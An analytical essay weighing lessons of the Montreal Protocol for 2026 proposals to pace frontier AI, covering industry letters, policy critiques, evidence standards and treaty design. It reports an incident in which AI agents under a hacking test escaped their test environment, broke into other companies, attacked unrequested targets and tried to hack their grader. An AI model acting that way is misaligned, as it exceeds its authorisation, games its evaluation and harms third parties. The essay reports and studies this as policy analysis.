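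On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives and that the tools were meant for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

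The argument for the letter is that coordination takes time to prepare. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that unless companies and governments lay the groundwork now, they will be unable to coordinate later or will have to use much worse methods. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Preparation is easier to justify than an immediate slowdown, because little is lost if nobody ever needs the tools. But a government that had them would still have to decide what evidence was enough to use them.

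Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time has come to slow AI development, for two reasons. One is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is that OpenAI's systems breached the company Hugging Face that July. He proposes that developers give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

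Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first proposed one. He asked then, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing such behaviour. Today's models do show this behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the value of a slowdown depends on what people can learn during it.

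Amodei's company would bear some of the cost, so he is more persuasive than someone with nothing to lose. But he also says a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work without giving up commercial advantage, and Anthropic is one of the leading developers. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale.

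Others think this far too mild. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would shut down research and development towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The annotations advise against taking smaller steps first, because the situation may not become much clearer "before it's too late". West Germany made a weaker form of this argument in April 1987. The stronger form depends on the danger being both real and nearly impossible to see in advance, so it will not persuade people who doubt that the danger is real.

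### The case for waiting, or for measures that help anyway

The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as earlier technologies did, though they call this the "median outcome", not a certainty. In conference slides with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects are decades away and that preparations for catastrophe need more work but "we're on track".

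They also object to basing policy on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. An insurer can price fire insurance from records of thousands of house fires, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. In an earlier book they wrote that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Benedick's argument implies weighing the expected harm from delay against the expected saving. That requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the result will be unreliable if the estimate is little more than a guess.

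Narayanan and Kapoor would still have governments do a good deal. They want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal and to build resilience, the ability to limit and recover from damage whatever causes it. The summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides this into four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that later defences will need;
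- taking steps that help however AI develops;
- taking steps that suit AI as a normal technology, on the assumption that people keep control of it.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic restrictions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence, arguing that they would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review in Jotwell adds that this argument does not apply to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

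Resilience avoids the need to estimate the probability of harm only when a measure is worth taking whether or not the danger is real. That is probably true of better computer security, but it is not true of slowing AI development, which sacrifices benefits if the danger is not real. A government that declines to estimate the risk has therefore still made a choice about whether to slow development. The last kind of measure also assumes human control, which the other side doubts. AI can cause some harm before it spreads through the economy. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by AI agents that it had never chosen to use.

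In September 2026 President Trump rejected the slowdown, according to Alberto, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported at the end of the month that he had vowed never to "stifle" the technology. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts that at the UN Security Council his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control. Trump's argument about winning can hold even if AI is unsafe, as long as falling behind China would be worse, so it could still hold after a good deal of new evidence about risk.

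The president did accept some oversight. Days later he announced a voluntary accord in which technology companies promised to monitor their models internally, have a team verify the monitoring, and submit to outside auditors and independent board oversight. He called the promises "morally binding". The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. These are mostly process measures of the kind Casper and his co-authors recommend, but they have no legal force.

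Chinese commentators were no more receptive to Amodei. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

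### Rules that produce evidence

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) takes a middle position, arguing that policy should draw on scientific evidence and also help to generate it. It suggests that when experts disagree about a type of risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster.

Several of them had put more weight on proof in a 2024 article, which said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and his co-authors criticised the article's proposed milestones as too vague to act on. They also pointed out that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to AI companies. A note later added to the article acknowledged that several authors had affiliations the article did not list.

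The camps overlap more than this exchange suggests. Narayanan co-wrote the *Science* article, and Casper and his co-authors thank Bommasani for discussions. All of them want governments to learn more about what developers are doing. They disagree about what should happen to AI development in the meantime and how alarming the findings would have to be for governments to impose limits.

Getting evidence sooner can strengthen the case for waiting. In the earlier worked example, governments did better by waiting if decisive evidence was two years away and by acting if it was ten years away. A government that requires developers to test and report may therefore have good reason to delay costlier restrictions, as long as the danger does not grow faster than the evidence arrives. Such testing is informative only if it could point to either danger or safety. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that an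 honest search must also be able to find "evidence of a lack of danger".

### Where the AI evidence stands

The five steps of proof for CFCs have rough counterparts for AI, but whether each step has been met depends on the kind of harm. The table leaves out harms that are already documented, such as those from deepfakes.

| Step for CFCs | Counterpart for AI | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control |
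|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism shown | Tests show how AI could cause the harm | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| Chlorine found in the stratosphere | Existing systems have the necessary ability | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| Ozone loss measured | Someone has recorded actual harm | Yes, small | None known | Yes, small |
| Loss attributed to CFCs | Investigators have traced it to AI | Yes | None known | Yes, but they may differ on why |
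| Injury shown | People have suffered serious harm | Not at Hugging Face | None known | None known |

The entries for cyberattack and loss of control are based largely on the July breach. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on the test when they escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

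Citing an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Amodei describes a swarm of agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system that graded them. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to Axios, its chief executive said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models.

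The breach is strong evidence, beyond a model projection, that existing agents can cooperate on a real attack that nobody asked for and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and the agents were already trying to break into computers as part of a hacking test. The breach does not show that agents doing ordinary work would behave the same way, or that agents could keep going once people tried to stop them.

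Amodei fills the gap with a forecast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would require agents to become much more capable while still behaving about as badly, and everyone else's defences to fall behind. Recent trends support the first condition. The other two are less certain, especially now that the breach has given companies a reason to improve both training and containment. The forecast can be checked within a year, much sooner than the ozone projections for 2050.

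The right policy also depends heavily on whether the year's hacks reflect an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, a distinction Alberto considers irrelevant. Enforceable security rules might prevent most repeats if the main fault was a badly secured test. But if training tends to produce agents that pursue a score by any available means, better security would only delay more hacks.

The most direct evidence on biological weapons is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models, and the help made no significant difference. This counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn beginners into competent biologists, since practical laboratory work evidently required more than good written advice.

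A trial of this size can miss a sizeable effect. If each of two groups has n people and their average success rate is r, the difference between them has to exceed roughly this amount to stand out from chance:

1.96 × √(2 × r × (1 − r) / n)

Suppose the 153 people were divided evenly, with about 76 in each group. If half of the unaided group succeeded, the aided group's rate would have to be about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. If only one in twenty succeeded unaided, AI would have to nearly triple the rate. A smaller improvement could still matter if many people made the attempt. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who need less help with basic technique, or the stronger models released since. Like the flat ultraviolet record of the 1980s, its result weakens claims of present harm but settles little about the future.

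### Limits proposed in late 2026

Between October and December, the argument moved from whether to slow AI to what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicts that getting every leading developer to agree would be hard.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until researchers had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea, and that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

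perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

A limit on perplexity would let companies restrain something they can measure without first agreeing on the chance of catastrophe, much as governments could limit chlorine without agreeing on a figure for ozone loss. However, perplexity is less closely linked to danger than chlorine is, because developers can use later training to make a model much better at long tasks without lowering its perplexity, and because the score changes with the text used for the test. Pachocki mentioned other measurements, but he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

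*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed at the end of November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The first three are process rules, but the last two are substantive and so need stronger evidence by the standard that Casper and his co-authors set. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

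Anthropic adopted some limits without waiting for a law. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait suggests how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept while its competitors are free to carry on.

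Replying in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they would bind an unwilling company, which could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice if it could not. With this last criticism, he asks a developer for evidence of safety, which few people in the debate do. Most expect critics to prove that AI is dangerous.

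Legislation may now have a better chance in America. The Democrats made sweeping gains in the November midterms, and *The Straits Times* expects closer scrutiny of technology companies, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

### What people in the AI debate claim from the ozone treaty

People concerned about AI were interested in the ozone story well before this dispute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers, gave its 2021 award to Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen for their work on the ozone layer. Since then, writers on AI have drawn several lessons from the treaty, some of which conflict.

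The simplest lesson drawn from the ozone treaty is that governments can cooperate to restrain a technology. A speaker on a podcast transcribed by Matter answers the claim that this is impossible by saying that 198 countries agreed in the 1980s to regulate a chemical industry. About that many have joined the treaty since, but far fewer signed it in 1987. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* makes the point more carefully and accurately. Its speaker lists the treaty beside those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as evidence that governments have done comparable things before, but warns against concluding that a treaty on superintelligence would be normal or easy.

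*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument that is closer to Benedick's. It cites the Protocol's preamble in support of a precautionary principle in international environmental law, and argues that governments should apply the principle to AI. But the preamble also ties eliminating the chemicals to scientific developments, so a government that wanted more evidence before strict limits could quote the same text.

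*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a lesson nearly opposite to Benedick's. It attributes the treaty's success to "clear scientific consensus on risks", alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that helped developing countries. *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety* similarly claims that governments acted unusually quickly once scientists accepted the evidence of ozone depletion. These descriptions fit the 1990 London agreement better than the Montreal one. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about the size of the danger, most uses of CFCs had no ready substitute, and the fund for developing countries did not yet exist.

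A reader who mistakenly thinks that scientific consensus preceded the 1987 ozone agreement will conclude that AI is not ready for a treaty because experts disagree about its risks. Benedick's chronology removes that objection, though it does not show that early action works. Perlo (2025) points out in *After Paris* that climate negotiators also began before the science was settled, and that their agreements have failed to prevent warming.

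Casper and his co-authors quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who say that in early studies of the ozone hole and global warming, scientists predicted damage before anyone detected it. This is true of global ozone depletion by CFCs, but no model had foreseen the hole itself. Casper and his co-authors also list ozone among the cases in which industry used scientific doubt to delay regulation. DuPont and the European producers did so for years, but in 1986 DuPont's scientists helped persuade the company to accept limits. Industry researchers therefore contributed evidence as well as delay, as they do in AI.

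*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how countries can leave such agreements, notes that a country could withdraw from the Vienna Convention only after four years, and that the Protocol has the same condition. No country has withdrawn from either treaty. That record is encouraging, but the Protocol's members found substitutes for the chemicals they gave up.

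## Where the ozone case does and does not fit AI

In 1987, governments had projections they could compare, something measurable to limit, and a fairly cheap way to do without most of it. AI policymakers in late 2026 have less of all three. The two cases are more alike in their number of leading producers, and evidence about AI arrives much faster than evidence about ozone did.

### Forecasts that rivals can compare

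At Würzburg, every model projected some ozone loss from the same emissions, so governments argued about the size of the danger and not its existence.

AI experts disagree about whether the worst dangers exist at all. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known scientists, estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will end humanity within thirty years. Perlo recounts that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S.", while the equally distinguished Yoshua Bengio took them seriously. The first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote in early 2025, recorded a similar split over timing. Some thought risks such as loss of control were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years. Experts remain divided, as Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm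 of agents within a year and Narayanan thinks AI's transformative effects are decades off.

Disagreement on this scale can change the decision. The threshold of about 17 per cent in the earlier worked example falls inside Hinton's range. A government with real figures could easily find that the low end of one respected expert's range justified one choice and the high end justified the other.

Forecasters could run a comparison like Würzburg's if they agreed on what to put in and what to report.

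| | Würzburg, 1987 | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nine sets of controls | No limits; a 14-day or 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next; a cap on training; each with and without China |
| Shared inputs | Emissions of each gas, growth of methane, compliance | Computing power by country, rate of improvement in algorithms, number of agents in use, compliance |
| Intermediate output | Chlorine in the stratosphere | Date when models reach set scores on agreed tests |
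| Final output | Percentage loss of column ozone | Serious incidents a year, and their cost |
| Check against reality | Present distribution of ozone | Scores and incidents of past models |

Forecasters would probably do best at predicting test scores, the intermediate output, because they can measure how scores have risen with computing power. Predicting harm from test scores is much harder, because harm depends on how attackers use the models, how well defenders respond and whether companies can contain their own agents, and nobody has an equation for these. The ozone models had a milder version of this problem, agreeing much better on chlorine than on ozone.

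Even a partial result would help governments decide which evidence to collect. If sceptics and pessimists ran the same cases and forecast similar dates for AI reaching given test scores, their remaining disagreement would be about how capable models affect society. The sceptics would have to take part, and so would Chinese researchers. Leaving them out would repeat UNEP's exclusion of Japan from the Würzburg meeting, which Japan had good reason to complain about. As with the ozone models, close agreement would still not show that the forecasts were right.

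### Something to count

A tonne of CFC-12 contains the same amount of chlorine no matter who makes it, so governments could set a percentage cut in weighted tonnes. The parties also had to report their figures every year, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power that a developer uses to train a model. It comes in expensive chips that fill large buildings, so governments can count it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a treaty that caps it, but concedes that AI would keep improving even under a cap lower than the amounts companies now commonly use. Developers would go on finding better algorithms and training data. Roughly, the effective computing power after t years is:

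C × 2^(t/d)

Suppose, for illustration, that every year better algorithms double what a given amount of physical computing power can do. Under a fixed cap on physical computing power, effective power would be 32 times higher after five years. Halving the cap would set developers back by one year, because one more doubling would make up the loss, and cutting it by 90 per cent would set them back by about 3.3 years. Halving CFC emissions, by contrast, halved the concentration that the gas would eventually reach.

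A cap would still slow AI, since companies could no longer improve models by adding hardware. But to stop capabilities from rising, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, which companies treat as a trade secret. Better algorithms would also let smaller developers reach a given capability with hardware that regulators weren't monitoring.

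Amodei prefers to limit capability itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants an expert agency to set thresholds and block the training or use of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't specify numbers for the thresholds. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds, but they share no common benchmark. OpenAI proposes perplexity as a measure, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

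Timing is another difficulty. A regulator can count chips before training starts but can test a model only once it partly exists, and by then it may already be dangerous. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, says that about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an internal research model. Rules that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered them. Governments would probably do best to use computing power to decide which developers to inspect, and tests to decide what those developers may do. This is a workable basis for regulation, but it does not give negotiators a single quantity to halve.

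### Substitutes and lost benefits

People bought CFCs to keep food cold or clean circuit boards, and other chemicals and methods could do those jobs. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, the political scientist Matthew Paterson says that "nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray".

AI's dangers come largely from the abilities that customers pay for. A model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. A true substitute would do the same work without the danger. The closest proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's plan to extract the algorithms a network has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Nobody can yet buy a system built this way in place of a leading model.

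*the success and failure of the montreal protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that fossil fuel companies resist change more than CFC makers did because they would have little left without their product. A ban would put AI developers in that position, but a slowdown would not, because they could keep selling the models they already have. Thresholds tied to safety might even give them the incentive that the 1987 treaty gave chemical companies, since they would need research on safeguards to get a better product to market.

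The benefits at stake are also much larger with AI. The EPA estimated the Protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He sells AI, so his forecast deserves the same caution as the chemical industry's warnings about lost jobs. But if he is even partly right, delaying AI would also harm people it could have cured.

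Large benefits from AI strengthen the case for waiting only when they grow faster than the harm. If AI made every figure in the worked example ten times larger, the threshold for acting would stay at about 17 per cent. But if unneeded controls would waste 100 units instead of 20, equal to the harm they might prevent, governments should act only when the danger is more likely than not. This supports short delays and targeted rules, and counts against long, general restrictions based on weak evidence.

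### How many producers

AI most resembles CFCs in how concentrated the industry is. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Korea Times puts America's share of AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most of the world's leading developers.

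The American share is close to the 78 per cent of CFC-12 use that the EPA attributed to industrial countries in 1985. At Würzburg, growth in the remaining fifth or so was enough to defeat a freeze, and the same could happen with AI.

Copying makes the problem worse. Every tonne of CFCs needed a factory, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Someone who steals the weights can do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change does. This is true of the people who use and adapt models, but much less so of those who train the largest ones. A treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would have to regulate the few developers of the largest models before those models spread.

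When an industry has few producers, an agreement between them is also legally suspect. In 1987 governments set the limits, so DuPont and its rivals did not have to agree on output among themselves. AI companies have discussed making such an agreement. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, based largely on the companies' public statements. Limits set by law would avoid most of this problem, which is a good reason to follow the ozone treaty's form.

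### Delay and irreversible harm

Delay was dangerous in the 1980s because CFCs stay in the air for so long. Training an AI model leaves no similar buildup behind. A company that trains a dangerous model, keeps it secure and then deletes it may have done no lasting harm.

In AI, irreversible harm is more likely to come from particular events, such as publishing a model's weights, having them stolen, or letting agents escape. The ozone argument about delay therefore applies better to rules on security and release than to an equal percentage cut for everyone. It also applies to knowledge, because a method for building a dangerous model would remain known after governments banned its use.

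AI is also moving much faster than ozone depletion did. Governments took thirty months to get from the failed talks of 1985 to a protocol, while chlorine rose by a few per cent a year. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, models had become more powerful but there were no new laws. Expert reviews every four years would be too slow for AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends letting a country leave an AI treaty on only four months' notice, because a company has built a leading data centre in about that time and members would need to respond if a non-member did the same.

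Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach the critical level. On that assumption, six of Anthropic's proposed 14-day waits could add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The total would be smaller if developers used the time to make progress with older models. Häggström thinks that even a large reduction in speed would be inadequate, and compares the situation to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. His comparison works if the danger is close, which the forecasters disagree about.

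### What a state gains by staying out

A country that refused to join the ozone treaty could keep making cheap CFCs, but this brought it no military power. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 they offered poorer members money to switch away from them through a fund. The fund had received $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center. Frank Biermann, a governance scholar whom GESDA interviewed, says it is still unclear whether the money or the trade restrictions did more.

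A state that stays out of an AI treaty might overtake its rivals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American developers observed two full 90-day waits and Chinese developers observed none, the Americans could lose about six of those months. thezvi thinks this worry is exaggerated, because catching up with the leaders is easier than moving ahead of them. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei similarly argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. These arguments may hold for a modest slowdown but would not cover a long one.

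Advanced chips offer more trade leverage than the ozone negotiators had, since American rules already restrict their sale. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington still licenses the sale of some, including Nvidia's H200 processors. But chips are hard to use as a reward. The ozone fund made compliance easier by paying for substitutes, whereas giving an AI treaty's members more chips would supply them with what the treaty limits. The restrictions also exist to keep China behind, and China would have little reason to join a treaty that preserved them.

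Verification was easier for ozone than it would be for AI because scientists could check governments' reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned, were rising. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the source to illegal production in China, and the Chinese authorities then acted. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but they could not detect a better algorithm from outside. Some researchers propose hardware that would give each signatory a key to shut down the others' AI infrastructure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that no such hardware exists, in which case members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That may be enough to get governments to report incidents, but it is a weak basis for a limit that a government believes could make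 it lose a war.

### Why AI companies ask for limits

On 30 November 2026 the leading laboratories called for restraint within hours of one another. Ya Libnan describes Amodei's second essay and a memo by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and said companies should prove their safeguards before each new level. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control.

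American CFC producers also accepted limits on their own industry in September 1986, but weaker ones than Amodei supports. They accepted a limit on growth and opposed immediate cuts, while Amodei wants the government to be able to block his own company's training runs.

Some evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei says no incident forced the delay to Anthropic's next model. Diario TI reports that he wants federal law to let states go further and to leave companies liable for the harm they cause. A company seeking protection would not obviously ask for either. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

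There is also evidence for the commercial reading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when training was due to begin, so nobody outside can confirm the delay. The company had already told investors in October, before its share sale, about a delay of more than a month. It also released new products on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the essay was published, although some funds had to buy them because a stock index was adding the company that day. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument that a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last.

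David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the Trump administration took the same view of the companies' request for exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that real capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas this argument is taking place in front of a wary public.

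One way to weigh the two readings is to ask which companies each proposal would hurt most. Audits and risk reports cost roughly the same for any developer, so they burden small ones most. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he does not say where that line falls, and Sacks's objection will have force until somebody draws it. A compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest new model, because it has the most to gain from using that model at once. Anthropic's support for a wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for audits. It is not conclusive, since a leader may also like a rule that stops a rival from suddenly overtaking it.

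DuPont also had both motives. It hoped to sell substitutes at a much higher price, but its scientists' warning about ozone was still correct. The AI companies have no substitute to sell, so their likely gains are weaker competition and lower spending. Governments can ask whether a rule would work even if the companies were insincere, without settling what Amodei or Altman really believes. That test favours outside inspection and legal penalties over promises. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. People died after Boeing, trying to catch up with Airbus, hid the aircraft's limitations.

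### Is ozone the wrong model?

Governments want powerful AI for wealth and for war, whereas no government wanted chlorine in the stratosphere. In the ozone case, better evidence of danger gave every country more reason to cooperate. Evidence that AI is extremely powerful could give countries less reason to cooperate, because a government that believes it may decide that it has to build the technology first. On this view, nuclear weapons are the better comparison, and negotiators can learn little from the ozone treaty about rivals who see the dangerous thing as a prize. President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which VOA reports, suggests that this view describes current politics fairly well.

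The best reply to the objection is that it conflates two kinds of evidence. Proof that AI can break into an enemy's computers encourages a race, but proof that developers cannot control their own agents does not, because a state gains nothing from a weapon it cannot control. Rival governments may therefore share an interest in preventing loss of control, much as they shared one on ozone. There are small signs of this. The United States and China agreed in 2024 not to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary said that their leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, although no written statement recorded this.

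The nuclear comparison also fits AI imperfectly, because governments that negotiated over nuclear weapons had already seen what the weapons did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima with the present lack of consensus on AI's risks. The ozone negotiators had no such demonstration of global harm, so their decision is the better guide to acting on incomplete evidence, though nuclear agreements are the better guide to verification between rivals. This argument for the ozone comparison fails if each government is confident that it can control its own AI and worries only about the other's.

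### Three claims to keep apart

People who cite the Montreal Protocol in the AI debate often treat three claims as one: governments need not wait for proof, they can agree on a modest first step and revise it, and they can go on to eliminate the danger almost completely.

The argument for acting before proof also applies to AI, because it rests on weighing the harm from delay against the burden of action. But it supports strong measures on AI less than it supported cuts in CFCs. The negotiators of 1987 had a well-tested mechanism and models that agreed on the direction of the effect. For loss of control of AI, governments have a few alarming incidents and expert estimates of the probability that range from negligible to 20 per cent. The lack of proof is therefore a poor reason to reject measures that impose little burden or produce evidence, but a better reason to hesitate over burdensome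 ones.

The claim about a first step partly holds for AI. Mostafa Tolba called the Protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Amodei's list of possible international agreements, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, also moves from easier steps to harder ones. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons would be easiest, common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. Governments could agree on the ban without settling disputes over the forecasts. However, the first step in 1987 was a binding cut with fixed dates, and neither the White House accord nor the incident channel with China is binding in that way.

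The ozone controls began loosely and became stricter, whereas an AI treaty might have to start strict and be relaxed later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects most limits on AI to end eventually because of the benefits given up, and recommends a fixed period of restraint during which a new organisation works out when members can safely relax the limits. Governments might be more willing to sign a temporary treaty, but developers could spend the period preparing to race when it ended.

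The claim about elimination does not carry over to AI. Governments decided to phase out CFCs only in 1990, when they had proof of harm, substitutes were on the way, and they were setting up a fund to pay for the change. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a moratorium on advanced AI outside one international institution, cites the Protocol as a precedent. It gives a simpler account, in which scientists discovered that CFCs were creating the ozone hole and governments then agreed to phase them out.

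None of those conditions holds for advanced AI as a whole, but they come closer to holding for particular uses. Governments might completely ban the use of AI to help design biological weapons, because hardly anyone would lose a legitimate benefit. A ban on superintelligence would need a different argument, that the danger is great enough to justify giving up the benefits with nothing to replace them.
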